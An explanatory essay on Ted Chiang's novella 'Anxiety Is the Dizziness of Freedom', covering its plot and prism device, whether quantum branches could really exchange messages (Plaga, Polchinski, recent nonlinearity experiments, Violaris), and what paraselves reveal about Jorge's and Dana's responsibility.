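# Ted Chiang's "Anxiety Is the Dizziness of Freedom": conversations with parallel selves

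## What happens in the story, and what can a prism do?

Ted Chiang's science fiction novella "Anxiety Is the Dizziness of Freedom" is set in a near future in which people can rent or buy a device called a prism. A prism splits history into two branches and lets people in one talk to people in the other, including other versions of themselves, called paraselves. The plot follows a shop worker caught up in two prism frauds and a therapist who cannot forgive herself for a lie she told at school.

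Knopf published the novella in May 2019 as the last of the nine stories in *Exhalation*, Chiang's second collection. An abridged version, "Better Versions of You", had come out on April 28 in The New York Times Magazine's fiction supplement, according to Worlds Without End's *Anxiety Is the Dizziness of Freedom*. The Hugo Awards' *2020 Hugo Awards* lists the novella among six finalists in its category, and it also received Nebula and Locus nominations. The title is a phrase from *The Concept of Anxiety* (1844), in which the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard describes the vertigo of a person who sees how many ways of living are open to them. While writing the story, Chiang also read two more recent works of philosophy, Daniel Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* and Robert Kane's *The Significance of Free Will*, according to Eagan's *Book review* (2025).

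### Many worlds, branches and branch weight

Quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms and particles, allows a particle to be in a combination of states that look mutually exclusive. An electron, for instance, has a property called spin, and a measurement of spin along a given direction always yields one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of both:

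a (up) + b (down)

The numbers a and b are amplitudes. The measurement yields "up" with probability |a|² and "down" with probability |b|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. In the usual textbook account, only the result that the experimenter sees survives the measurement, and the other part of the superposition vanishes. Physicists have long puzzled over why it would vanish, since measuring instruments are made of atoms that obey the same theory.

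The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, does without the vanishing. The instrument joins the superposition, and so does whoever reads it:

a (electron up, observer sees "up") + b (electron down, observer sees "down")

Both results occur, each in its own branch, a nearly independent history with its own copy of the observer, who remembers only that result. The two copies do not notice each other because contact with air, light and everything else nearby soon stops the branches from affecting one another. Physicists call this process decoherence.

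A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, which plays the role of a probability. An even measurement gives two branches of weight ½, while an uneven one might give branches of weight 0.9 and 0.1. Life in the lighter branch feels no less real to the people in it, but someone about to make the measurement should assign a probability of 0.9 to finding herself in the heavier one. When a branch splits again, the new branches share its weight, so two even splits in a row leave four branches of weight ¼.

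If the many-worlds interpretation is true, splitting is "ubiquitous", as Aeon's *Why identity morality and faith splinter in the multiverse* puts it, and the world was splitting constantly, with or without laboratory experiments, long before anyone built a prism. Chiang calls himself agnostic about the interpretation in his notes to the collection, but he assumes it is true for the story and adds one invention, a channel between two branches.

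### How a prism works

The word "prism" is a near-acronym of "Plaga interworld signaling mechanism". The name refers to the physicist Rainer Plaga, who proposed a real experiment for signalling between branches in the 1990s. Women Write About Comics' *2020 Hugo Awards Reviews* quotes the passage in which Chiang explains the device. Every prism has a small red light and a small blue one. When activated, it performs a quantum measurement with two equally likely outcomes. One outcome turns on the red light, and the other turns on the blue.

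Suppose a woman activates a prism on January 1, 2000. There are now two branches of equal weight. In one she sees a red light on the prism, and in the other a blue one. The two women share every memory up to that moment, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Each can send text, sound or video to the other through her prism.

Their worlds soon diverge, because the difference of a light is enough to disturb the air. Emory ScholarBlogs' *Anxiety Is the Dizziness of Freedom* quotes the story's explanation that the gravity of a single atom a metre away can alter the collisions between air molecules, and that in turbulent air such a change grows to visible size in about a minute. The New York Review of Books notes that after a month the weather in one branch no longer tracks the weather in the other. Conception is just as sensitive, so parents who conceive after the split have a different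 child in each branch, and those children are genetically siblings. Reactor's *Ted Chiang’s “Anxiety is the Dizziness of Freedom” Transforms the Familiar* (2020) highlights the story's example of a time traveller who wants to prevent Hitler's rise. The traveller would only have to disturb one oxygen molecule a month before Hitler's conception, but doing so would also replace everyone else of Hitler's age or younger.

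Each prism can transmit only a fixed amount of data, which the characters call its pad, like a pad of writing paper. By the time of the story, an ordinary prism holds a few gigabytes. That is enough for a lifetime of text messages but only a few hours of video, according to the blog essay *On “Anxiety is the Dizziness of Freedom”* (2023). Nobody can refill the pad, and once it runs out, the two branches lose contact for good. A new prism can't restore contact, because activating it makes a new fork and connects to a different branch. Only a person at the matching prism can answer, so a user can reach her paraself only when the paraself is there.

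A prism's activation date also limits what it can reveal, and much of the plot depends on this. A prism activated in 2010 connects two branches with the same history up to that moment. A woman who turned down a marriage proposal in 2005 cannot use it to learn how the marriage would have gone, because her parallel self turned down the same man. She needs a prism that she or someone else activated before she gave her answer. Even that prism connects to only one other branch, and she may have refused him there too. A prism creates the fork between the two branches it connects and cannot search existing branches for one in which things went well, so nearly all the lives a person might have led remain out of reach.

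In a passage of the novella that Axvig reproduces in *Quantum Mechanics, Contingency, and Freedom*, experts explain to a worried public that quantum events produce new branches and that making a decision, a classical process, does not. Some descriptions of the story blur this distinction. *SciFi Novella Review* (Book/Game/Movie Reviews/Talk and Other Miscellany, 2020) has universes branching off from choices taken and not taken, and Vint's *The Technologies That Remake Us* (2019) describes worlds that could result from moments of decisive choice. A person can, however, tie a choice to a quantum event. White's *Existential Responsibility in Kierkegaard, Nietzsche, and Chiang* describes how some users resolve in advance to take one path if the light is red and the other if it is blue. If both versions keep to the plan, each can find out how the other option went.

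### What people do with prisms

Prisms were at first too expensive for private buyers, so companies owned them and charged customers for time. SelfTalk, the chain of shops where much of the story takes place, grew by renting them out this way. Then prices fell, people bought their own, and SelfTalk began to fail. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Exhalation by Ted Chiang* compares it to the video rental chain Blockbuster. An old prism with most of its pad unused keeps its value because it lets the user talk to a paraself whose life has been diverging for years, rather than one who has lived nearly the same few weeks.

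A trade in information has developed around this scarcity. Wolfe writes that data brokers sell customers news of their other lives, and that historians and meteorologists also find the devices useful. The Nation's *Ted Chiang’s Sci-Fi Goes Beyond the Promise of Technology* adds sports and celebrity fans who follow events in several branches, people who ask their paraselves for dating advice, and authors who find that readers prefer the books their paraselves wrote. A few users buy several prisms and try to make all their paraselves lead the same life. When this fails because the branches drift apart, they buy more prisms and start again.

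The story includes a support group for the many users whom prisms leave unhappy. One member, Zareenah, cannot get her niece into Vassar College although her paraself did, and blames herself. Another, Lyle, took a job and then learned that the paraself who had declined it was happier. He also learned that his paraself was dating a woman named Becca, and he used what he knew to win over the Becca in his own branch. It went badly when he tried to get a recommendation from the other Becca. Jorge, whom the group's therapist also counsels, slashed his manager's tires and takes comfort in hearing that six of his paraselves did not.

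### The plot

Nat is a recovering drug addict who works at SelfTalk under a manager named Morrow. Because the rental business is failing, Morrow has turned to fraud. His first victim is Jessica Oehlsen, an elderly woman with a few months to live. He puts her in touch with a paraself whose doctors expect her to live for several years, then persuades Jessica to leave her remaining money to this other Jessica through a holding account. A prism can send messages between branches but cannot transfer money, so the money goes to Morrow.

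He has help from his own paraself. Hughes and Eisikovits (2022), in *The Post-Dystopian Technorealism of Ted Chiang*, read this partnership as a sign that the prism gives existing dishonesty an outlet. A swindler who thinks up a plan before activating a prism gains an accomplice who already knows the whole plan, though the accomplice may see no profit in it and back out.

The second, more ambitious scheme involves the pop singer Scott Otsuka, who survived a car crash that killed his husband, the film star Roderick Ferris. Scott has been looking for a prism that would let him talk to a Roderick who survived the crash but lost his Scott. Such prisms are hard to find because they must date from before the crash, and many prisms that old connect to branches where the crash never happened. Scott does not want to intrude on the happy couple in those branches. Lyle does not know that his prism connects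 to a branch where only Roderick survived. Morrow plans to buy it cheaply and sell it to Scott for a great deal of money, while the Morrow in the other branch does the same with Roderick.

So Nat joins the support group, where she pretends to have owned a prism and tells the others how much better she feels since selling it. After some months, this persuades Lyle to bring his own prism to SelfTalk. Scott, unlike Jessica Oehlsen, would be getting something real, but the plan deceives Lyle, who does not know what he is selling. Shortly afterwards, Jessica's son Glenn comes into the shop to demand his mother's money. Morrow refuses, and Glenn shoots him dead.

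Dana, the therapist who leads the group, has never used a prism. On a school trip to Washington, she shared a room with her best friend Vinessa. Both had brought Vicodin, a prescription painkiller, and when teachers found it, Dana said the pills were Vinessa's. The school punished Vinessa, whose life then went badly wrong, and Dana has been giving her money ever since. When Vinessa turns up to ask for college tuition, Nat overhears part of the conversation. She takes Vinessa for a drink, hears her side, and concludes that, fifteen years after the trip, Vinessa is responsible for her own troubles.

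After Morrow dies, Nat continues the sale alone. She asks the group why she should do the right thing if another Nat will do the opposite, and Dana answers that a good decision makes better selves more likely in future branches. Scott is willing to pay a high price for any extra time with Roderick. The scene ends with Nat's finger over the button that accepts the transfer.

Summaries of the story disagree about what Nat does next. In Writing Atlas' *Anxiety Is the Dizziness of Freedom*, she turns down the payment. In SuperSummary's *Exhalation*, she takes the money and spends it on Dana, and Hughes and Eisikovits read the ending the same way. This second version fits the rest of the plot better, because what Nat does for Dana is very expensive.

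In the last scene Dana finds an unmarked package at her door. It contains a tablet with half a dozen videos from branches in which she did not blame Vinessa. In one she said the pills were hers, and in another both girls confessed. Vinessa's life went badly wrong every time. The prisms used to get the videos were fifteen years old, and each still had enough pad left for video, which uses more pad than any other kind of message. Dana never learns who sent them. By then Nat has moved to another town, where she tells a Narcotics Anonymous meeting that being generous is hard for her after so many small selfish decisions.

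### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the novella. Wolfe called it the most impressive of the collection's new stories, and The Nation called it both the best and the "pulpiest" story in the book. The most common complaint is about its characters. The Emory writer, a teacher who loves the story, reports that a class discussed its "oddly flat and puppet-like characters" and many shifts of viewpoint with some distaste. Wolfe makes a milder form of this complaint about Chiang's fiction in general, saying that its characters can read like illustrations of ideas.

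## Could two branches really exchange messages?

Standard quantum mechanics does not let two branches exchange messages the way they do in the story. Rainer Plaga, the physicist the prism is named after, argued in 1995 that it does allow this and designed an experiment to prove it, but his argument contains a mistake. Messages would be possible if the theory were slightly wrong in one particular respect, but physicists have looked for such an error and found none. In a 2026 thought experiment, a message does pass between branches under the standard theory, but this requires an outsider with complete control over the people involved.

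### Plaga's trapped ion

In *Proposal for an experimental test of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* (1995), Plaga relied on the fact that decoherence takes time. A laboratory bench decoheres almost instantly, but an ion (an electrically charged atom) in a vacuum trap can go for seconds without touching anything. Plaga reasoned that such an ion would belong to both branches for a while after a split and could act as a "gateway state" between them.

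His experimenter, Silvia, puts the ion in its lowest-energy state and then sends a photon towards a polarising filter, which lets it through with probability ½. That creates two branches. Silvia1 sees the photon come through and switches on a microwave emitter, which excites the ion to a higher energy. Silvia2 sees no photon, leaves the emitter off, waits a little and then checks the ion with a laser. She knows that the ion was unexcited before the split, so if she found it excited, she would know that Silvia1 exists. With more ions, the two could exchange a string of bits.

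Plaga took his figures from an existing experiment on single mercury ions. He calculated that stray gas atoms would take about 8 seconds to decohere the ion at room temperature and a pressure of one nanobar, about a billionth of an atmosphere. A better vacuum would give Silvia longer. In the simplest version of his calculation, Silvia2 finds the ion excited every time. When he allowed for the ion's gradual decoherence during the microwave pulse, the probability fell to 0.163. That would still have been easy to detect, because the mercury experimenters had repeated their cycle of preparation and measurement hundreds of times.

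He expected physicists to use the effect to study chaos and to collect better statistics on rare processes. Outside physics, he foresaw "truly mind-boggling possibilities" in psychological research and in extending the computing power of machines and people. He also mentioned sending television pictures, but left the problem of transmitting so much data for later. Reading an ion normally decoheres it completely, so a device with a fixed stock of ions would eventually use them up, much as a prism uses up its pad.

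Plaga anticipated the objection that Silvia2 would be getting energy from nowhere. He replied that energy only has to balance over all branches together, and that Silvia1 loses whatever Silvia2 gains. The mathematical physicist John Baez (1995), in *This Week's Finds in Mathematical Physics (Week 68)*, pointed out that decoherence usually prevents such exchanges between branches and asked why the ion would be different. He found Plaga's paper "quite sketchy at the crucial point".

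### Why linearity rules it out

The crucial point is the moment when Silvia1 excites the ion. Just before it, leaving out the two equal amplitudes, the state is:

(Silvia1, ion unexcited) + (Silvia2, ion unexcited)

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would if the other parts were absent. On its own, the first part becomes "Silvia1, ion excited", because Silvia1 has a microwave emitter running. The second part contains no microwaves, so its ion stays as it was. The result is:

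(Silvia1, ion excited) + (Silvia2, ion unexcited)

In Plaga's final state the ion is excited in both parts, although nothing in Silvia2's part could have excited it. Isolating the ion doesn't help, because a pulse that exists in only one branch ties the ion's state to that branch. The two branches therefore stop sharing the ion as soon as Silvia1 tries to use it.

The same reasoning covers every other device. Call the sender's branch S and the receiver's branch R, with amplitudes a and b, and let U stand for everything that quantum mechanics makes happen over the next hour. Linearity says that

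U(aS + bR) = aU(S) + bU(R)

If the sender does something else, S changes and so does the first term. The second term, bU(R), stays the same, and it contains everything the receiver sees. Her results therefore have the same probabilities whatever the sender does, and even if the sender did not exist. The two terms can interfere only if they arrive at the same physical state, down to the last air molecule, and by then no trace would remain of a separate sender who remembered sending anything.

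This argument does not depend on energy, so it also works for an ion with two states of the same energy. It also rules out a subtler scheme in which Silvia1 measures the ion instead of exciting it and Silvia2 checks whether it is still in a superposition, because Silvia1's measurement changes only her own term.

In an exchange preserved in Chen's *Re: MWI experiment proposal* (2002), the programmer Hal Finney came to doubt Plaga because of what communication between branches would let computers do. Each branch could try a different solution to a hard problem, and the branch that succeeded could send its answer to the rest. Quantum computers could then easily solve NP-complete problems, a large class of difficult search problems. Finney believed researchers had already proved this impossible. That overstated what anyone knew in 2002, but he was right that such a computer would be far more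 powerful than the quantum computers physicists were trying to build.

### Polchinski's Everett phone

Linearity is a postulate that experiments could in principle show to be only approximately true. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics to give experimenters an alternative to test the standard theory against. His version allowed faster-than-light signals between distant particles. In *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, Polchinski (1991) found that changing the theory to forbid those signals necessarily allows communication between branches. He called this an "Everett phone".

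The physicist James Hartle describes how one branch could send a message to another in *Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes*. An observer measures whether an ion's spin is up or down, which creates two branches. In the "down" branch she either flips the spin or leaves it alone, and in the "up" branch she measures the spin again. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts "up" a second time, whatever her counterpart has done. In Weinberg's nonlinear theory, the probabilities depend on whether her counterpart flipped the spin, so the counterpart can send a message by choosing whether to flip it. This happens because each branch's evolution depends on the whole quantum state, and U(aS + bR) no longer separates into a sender's term and a receiver's term.

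Polchinski wrote that such communication "seems even more bizarre than faster-than-light communication", but he did not think it clearly inconsistent. Within months, Cramer (1991) described the idea to science fiction readers in *Quantum Telephones to Other Universes, to Times Past*, a column for *Analog*. He explained that a detectable nonlinearity would let people send messages either to other branches or to the past, depending on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Physicists have mostly treated the idea as a reason to doubt nonlinear theories. *A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (2026) still lists the Everett phone among the reasons for scepticism about them.

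### Looking for a leak

Experiments with beryllium ions soon put tight limits on Weinberg's theory. Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, then built a different nonlinear theory that rules out faster-than-light signals, and found that existing data barely constrained it. In their theory, an electrical device responds to the voltage in its own branch plus a small share of the average over all branches:

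effective voltage = V + ε⟨V⟩

Here ⟨V⟩ is the weighted average over the branches, and ε is an unknown number that is zero in standard quantum mechanics. The extra term survives decoherence, so an Everett phone of this kind would not need an isolated ion. This makes it much more like a prism than Plaga's apparatus is.

Polkovnikov, Gramolin and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Limit on Nonlinear State-Dependent Terms in Quantum Theory*, looked for the effect by measuring a qubit, a quantum system with two states, in an even superposition of 0 and 1. A computer set a voltage source to 3 volts if the result was 1 and left it off if the result was 0. The average over the two branches is 1.5 volts, so the effect would make a meter show 1.5ε volts in the branch with the voltage off.

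An open switch can still let a little voltage through, which could be mistaken for a signal from another branch. As a control, the team used bits from an ordinary random number generator, which follows a fixed calculation and so does not create a second branch in which the voltage is on. The computer shuffled the bits from both sources, and the team settled its method of analysis before learning which bits came from which source.

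| Source of the bits | Number of bits | Mean reading with the voltage off, in billionths of a volt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random number generator | 60,000 | −0.307 ± 0.020 |
| IBM quantum processor | 30,000 | −0.316 ± 0.029 |
| Nuclear spin in a diamond | 10,717 | −0.302 ± 0.047 |

The meter showed a tiny voltage, but it was the same for all three kinds of bit within measurement error, so it came from the switch. The team concluded with 90% confidence that ε is smaller than 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A leak would have been evidence for many worlds, because in the textbook account the other branch has vanished and cannot leak, but finding no leak is consistent with both accounts.

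Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, used a powerful radio source instead of a steady voltage and cooled the sensitive part of the receiver to about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. They also found no effect, and lowered the limit to 1.15 × 10⁻¹². They call this an improvement of nearly 50 times, although the two published limits differ by a factor of about 41. Broz, You and colleagues (2022), in *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, had already reached 5.4 × 10⁻¹² by looking for an effect of one part of a trapped ion's superposition on the other before decoherence. The improvement over that result is roughly fivefold, though the teams state their uncertainties differently.

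The radio experimenters took care not to learn the value of any individual bit. If they had reacted to the results, their two branches might have diverged. The experiment works only if the source is on in one branch while the receiver is listening in the other. Prism users would find this timing very hard to arrange, since they and their paraselves may have lived different lives for years.

These limits also depend on Polkovnikov and colleagues' assumption that the universe has evolved almost classically, so that nearly all of the total branch weight contains their laboratory. If quantum events since the beginning have instead produced an enormous variety of branches, the laboratory would exist in only a tiny share of the total weight, ⟨V⟩ would be close to zero, and even a large ε would go unnoticed. *Redshifting the Cosmological Constant in Unimodular Gravity via Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*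 (2025) makes the same point, that a nonlinearity of order one could still produce null results in the laboratory. Such a nonlinearity would be little use for telephoning, however, because the other branches would drown out the caller. *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014) raises this problem for Polchinski's version too. Because Chiang's universe splits all the time, an Everett phone may well hardly work there.

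### Violaris's sealed laboratory

Linearity stops a person in one branch from influencing the other, but an outsider can still act on both. The physicist David Deutsch used this in a 1985 thought experiment. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* contrasts his proposal with Plaga's. In Plaga's, the branches have to interact almost immediately after the measurement, while in Deutsch's they can interact after any length of time, provided that the experimenter has a quantum computer able to simulate a human-level mind.

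Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, uses the same kind of control to send a message. A friend works in a sealed laboratory. Outside is Wigner, named after the physicist who invented this type of thought experiment, and he can perform any quantum operation on the laboratory, including on the friend's brain. The friend measures a qubit and goes into room 0 or room 1 depending on the result. Each room contains a blank sheet of paper. Leaving out the amplitudes again, the state is:

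(friend-0, blank memory, blank paper) + (friend-1, blank memory, blank paper)

Friend-1 now thinks of a message, M, and writes it down, while friend-0 does nothing:

(friend-0, blank memory, blank paper) + (friend-1, remembers M, M on paper)

Wigner undoes friend-1's memory of the message but leaves the writing alone:

(friend-0, blank memory, blank paper) + (friend-1, blank memory, M on paper)

Then he swaps the friends. He exchanges everything that distinguishes friend-0 from friend-1, including their rooms and their qubit results, but not the paper:

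(friend-1, blank memory, blank paper) + (friend-0, blank memory, M on paper)

Friend-0 now has a message that she did not write, and friend-1 can remember at most that she wrote something. Violaris proves that the sender has to lose her memory of the message, provided that Wigner's operations do not depend on what it says. If he left the memory in place, the swap would produce:

(friend-1, blank memory, blank paper) + (friend-0, remembers M, M on paper)

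Friend-0 would then remember thinking of M herself. Violaris concludes that such a swap would mix the two friends' minds instead of delivering a message from one to the other.

Wigner swaps the friends rather than the sheets of paper because an operation that exchanges M and a blank sheet depends on what M is. If he read the message to find out, he would become part of the superposition and lose his control over it. He can, however, know in advance how the friends differ, though he has to know it in detail. In Violaris's example, each friend is described by a string of ten bits, and the two strings differ in three places, so Wigner has to flip three bits. The swap becomes harder as the friends' lives diverge. A toy version with three qubits would probably run on today's quantum computers.

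Whether anything has crossed between branches is open to dispute. If the part of the superposition without the message had never existed, Wigner's operations would still turn friend-1 holding the paper into friend-0 holding the paper. The message stays in the same part of the superposition, and only the person holding it changes. The branch weights fit this description. If friend-1's branch starts with a weight of ⅔, the message has a weight of ⅔ both before and after the swap. Violaris accepts that one could describe the swap as turning each friend into the other, and says that nothing at this level of abstraction settles which description is right. If the swap does turn each friend into the other, the person who reads the message is the person who wrote it, after Wigner has altered her.

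This weakens the case for using the protocol as Violaris hopes to. Violaris argues that if friend-0 received a new mathematical proof, somebody must have discovered it, which would be evidence that friend-1 had been as real as friend-0. Such a test might even distinguish many worlds from Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation that also has no collapse but in which only one outcome is real. Baez's objection to Plaga also applies here. If both interpretations predict that the proof will appear on the paper, seeing it there cannot decide between them, and they would differ only in how they explain it. When the paper came out in January, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reportedly said on Facebook that it was wrong, but this second-hand report does not include his reasons.

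Prism users have no one to do for them what Wigner does for his friend. They live in the open air, among other people, and their branches soon diverge. To fill that role, someone would have to isolate the whole Earth, track the differences between its two versions, and swap them without disturbing the message. Even then, the users could not hold an ordinary conversation, because each would have to forget what she had said.

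## What do other versions of a person show about that person?

News from other branches can show how easily a person might have acted differently, or how much an act changed what followed, but not whether the act was wrong. Jorge, who slashed his manager's tires, and Dana, his therapist, both take comfort from such news, though Jorge at first takes more than the evidence justifies.

### Jorge's six paraselves

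Jorge's manager bullies him, and one day Jorge loses his temper and punctures the man's car tires. Nobody catches him. A few weeks later he has a data broker, Lydoscope, question six of his paraselves, which is cheap because their branches split from his only recently. The paraselves had fantasised about doing the same, and Axvig recounts that one came close on the same day, but none did it. Jorge concludes that the puncturing "was a freak accident" and reveals nothing important about him. He compares the news to a clear result from a medical test and decides he doesn't need to tell his wife.

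Let p be the chance that a man of Jorge's temperament, in Jorge's situation, punctures the tires. If the paraselves behave independently, the chance that all six refrain is (1 − p)⁶.

| Chance of puncturing the tires (p) | Chance that six paraselves all refrain | Chance that Jorge does it and all six refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 53.1% | 5.3% |
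| 1 in 100 | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.4% | 0.1% |

If Jorge were a man who would puncture the tires half the time in this situation, there would be only about a 2% chance that all six paraselves would refrain, so he has good evidence that he is not such a man. If he would do it one time in ten, the chance would be 53%, so six blameless paraselves would be unsurprising. Even a one-in-ten tendency is not negligible, because if the manager provoked Jorge as badly every month and the tendency stayed the same, Jorge would have a 72% chance of puncturing the tires at least once in a year.

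Jorge also leaves out a seventh result, his own. The last column of the table includes it, and it is evidence against a tiny tendency, because a man with a tiny tendency would probably not have punctured the tires in this branch either. The seven results are about fifty times as likely if the chance is one in ten as if it is one in a thousand. Unless Jorge already had strong reasons to think himself almost incapable of puncturing the tires, a moderate tendency explains the results better than a freak accident does.

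The calculation treats the six paraselves as independent tests of Jorge's character, but until recently they were all the same man. They share a childhood, a marriage and a manager, and they had the same mood and grievances when they split. Small differences grow quickly after a split, so by the day of the puncturing one may have slept badly and another sat in traffic. But something in their shared past may still have made all of them unusually calm or angry that month.

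Jorge might have equal numbers of good months, when he would puncture the tires one time in ten, and bad months, when he would do it nine times in ten. Overall he would do it half the time. Six paraselves from unrelated months would all refrain about 2% of the time, but six from the same month would all refrain about 27% of the time, because in a good month all six would refrain more often than not. Jorge's own act makes a good month less likely and lowers the 27% to about 5%, which is still about three times the figure for unrelated months. Paraselves from an older prism would tell him more about his character in general but less about this incident, since some of them would never have met this manager.

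Jorge also has only his parallel selves' word for what they did. One who had done the same thing and got away with it might well keep quiet, as this Jorge is doing with his wife.

Axvig notices that Jorge inconsistently attributes his paraselves' restraint to character but his own lapse to chance. If chance could lead one Jorge to puncture the tires, it could also have kept others from doing it, especially the one who came close. In the 2019 Very Bad Wizards podcast episode *Talking to Your (Alternate) Self*, the philosopher Tamler Sommers and the psychologist David Pizarro compare Jorge to a guard in the Stanford prison experiment who blames the situation for what he did. They see the appeal of the excuse, but they think Jorge has something in him that some people lack, and that his anger is a problem even in branches where he controls it.

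Dana makes a similar point with Jorge's comparison: a patient whose test comes back clear still has his symptoms. Some weeks later the manager makes Jorge so angry that he wants to smash things. He begins to wonder whether the test was sensitive enough, and thinks of questioning his paraselves again. Dana agrees that the puncturing was out of character, but tells him that he did it and has to take responsibility for it. By this she means telling his wife and thinking about his anger, rather than confessing to his employer. Very Bad Wizards describes this as a forward-looking kind of responsibility. If Jorge shrugs off the act, it may become a habit, so he has to own up to it to keep it out of character.

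### Dana's lie

Dana feels guilty because she believes that she wronged Vinessa by lying about the pills and that the lie ruined Vinessa's life. The videos she receives, from half a dozen branches in which she did not betray Vinessa, are evidence only about the second belief. Finding out whether an act made a difference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and those branches are as close to that comparison as anyone could get. Whether the lie was wrong depends on what Dana knew and did at the time. She let her best friend take all the blame for pills they had both brought, and nothing that happens to Vinessa in another branch changes that. If the videos had shown Vinessa flourishing, Dana would have had far more to make up for, but the lie itself would have been no more wrong.

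This matters in practice because Vinessa knows how guilty Dana feels and uses that guilt to get money from her, according to *On “Anxiety is the Dizziness of Freedom”*. The videos give Dana a reason to stop feeling that she owes Vinessa for how her whole life turned out. White concludes only that Dana is responsible for her own actions but is not the sole cause of Vinessa's, and Hughes and Eisikovits write that the videos relieve some of Dana's guilt. In SuperSummary's account, Dana forgives herself for what she did. She may have good reasons to, such as her age at the time, but the videos alone do not provide them.

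Six videos are limited evidence even on the question of harm, and the calculation is the same as for Jorge. If Vinessa would have done well half the time without the betrayal, the chance of six bad outcomes in a row would be about 2%. If she would have done well one time in ten, it would be about 53%. The lie therefore probably did not turn a promising life into a ruined one, but it may have taken away a small chance of a better one. Her six other lives have had fifteen years to diverge, which makes them a more varied sample than Jorge's paraselves, though they all share whatever had already gone wrong before the school trip. Dana also does not know who chose the videos, or whether the sender left out any in which Vinessa did well.

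A lie can also contribute to a life going wrong even if that life would have gone wrong anyway. An arsonist still burns down a house even if lightning would have struck it the next day. The school suspended Vinessa because of what Dana said, and later events in other branches cannot undo that harm.

Sommers and Pizarro remark that Dana's story runs opposite to much of the novella because different choices lead to the same result, as if character were destiny. They discuss this idea again in Very Bad Wizards' *More Chiang for Your Buck* (2019). But the character would be Vinessa's, and the videos do not show that it is to blame. An unhappy home or an early addiction could produce the same pattern, and she might bear little responsibility for either.

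The videos also show several Danas telling the truth, so she could have been honest too. By Jorge's reasoning, this would make her lie a freak accident. Dana could just as well take it as a reproach, because Axvig's remark that Jorge's paraselves "achieved where he failed" also applies to her and the honest Danas.

### Regret and envy

Teresa, another of Dana's clients, once turned down a marriage proposal from Andrew. She is considering paying a data broker, Crystal Ball, to look for a branch in which she accepted. But she is afraid of finding a Teresa who is blissfully happy with him, and she worries that this fear is petty. The hosts of Very Bad Wizards point out that she must be hoping her paraself is unhappy, which is a strange thing to wish on oneself.

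Dana warns Teresa that the broker may find no branch in which she accepted Andrew. Dana says this could mean that Teresa refused him out of a deep feeling and not on a whim, even if she felt undecided at the time. Pizarro recalls a graduate student who agonised over two job offers, although he could clearly see which one she would take. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence when it covers more branches. If Teresa had a one in ten chance of accepting, a search of six branches would find no acceptance about half the time, and a search of thirty only about 4% of the time. Prisms old enough to cover her decision are scarce, so Teresa may have to settle for a small search.

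The podcast calls prisms "regret machines", because a person would have made all the right decisions in only a few branches. Regret would be common even if nobody had chosen badly. If a woman compares her life with those of six paraselves, and luck alone determines who is happiest, each of the seven is equally likely to be the happiest. She therefore has a six in seven chance, about 86%, of finding at least one paraself who is happier than she is, and every extra prism raises that chance.

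A happier paraself proves that a better life was possible from the moment of the split, but not that it was likely or that any one choice made the difference. Lyle envies the paraself who turned down a job that he accepted, but the two have had different luck in everything else since. Zareenah blames herself for her niece's rejection by Vassar, but Axvig suggests that an admissions officer in her branch may have had a bad day. He also says that activating the prism may have been enough to cause the rejection. This could be true, since small disturbances spread quickly in the story, but Zareenah could not have foreseen it and has no reason to blame herself.

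Pizarro cannot think of a situation in which talking to a paraself would make him happy. If he met a miserable one, he would worry about him but also be glad not to be him. Sommers is more tempted. He would like to meet the Sommers who stuck with filmmaking instead of going to graduate school in philosophy, and he expects to pity paraselves who missed his lucky breaks more than he envies the successful ones. He thinks this is because he is content with how his choices have turned out, which most people in Dana's support group are not.

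### Kierkegaard and the oracle

Kierkegaard's *The Concept of Anxiety*, the source of Chiang's title, uses the biblical story of the Fall to examine how a person becomes a self. White uses Kierkegaard's book to interpret the novella in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Ted Chiang*. In Kierkegaard's account, animals feel no anxiety because they are not responsible for how they live. People feel it because they could live in many ways, can't know for certain which is right, and are responsible for the one they choose. In the sentence behind the title, freedom "looks down into its own possibility" and grabs something finite for support, as a dizzy person might at the edge of a drop. A person becomes a self only by committing to one path without conclusive reasons, in what Kierkegaard calls a "qualitative leap".

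One way to avoid the leap is to treat one's life as fate. A man consults an oracle, interprets its ambiguous answer to suit himself, acts on it, and then holds the oracle responsible. Kierkegaard's example is Napoleon longing for the sun of Austerlitz, where he had defeated the Austrian and Russian armies, as if his victories depended on the sun. White's modern equivalent is an athlete who credits a winning streak to an unwashed jersey. White sees the same evasion in prism users who let the red or blue light decide for them. They are still choosing, because the light has no effect on their lives until they act on it.

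The comparison suits someone who later says that the light made her do it. It is less fair to someone who has thought hard about two options and finds no reason to prefer either. Sommers flips coins for such decisions, though not for moral ones, partly to discover which result he is secretly hoping for. If he has no preference, he lets the coin decide rather than think for another two hours and still be undecided. A prism user can also hear from her paraself how the other option went, which no oracle offers. Very Bad Wizards compares this to a randomised controlled trial, although one with a single person in each group would not prove much.

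White argues that Jorge and Dana make opposite mistakes. Jorge tries to make chance responsible for his own act, while Dana takes responsibility for what Vinessa did. Jorge needs Dana's help to correct his mistake, and Dana needs Nat's help to correct hers. Axvig finds the clearest case of Kierkegaard's dizziness in Nat, who fears that her share of the money from Morrow's scheme could tempt her back to drugs. Morrow offers to keep the money safe for her, but she declines. Axvig reads his offer as a crutch that would have stopped her from developing.

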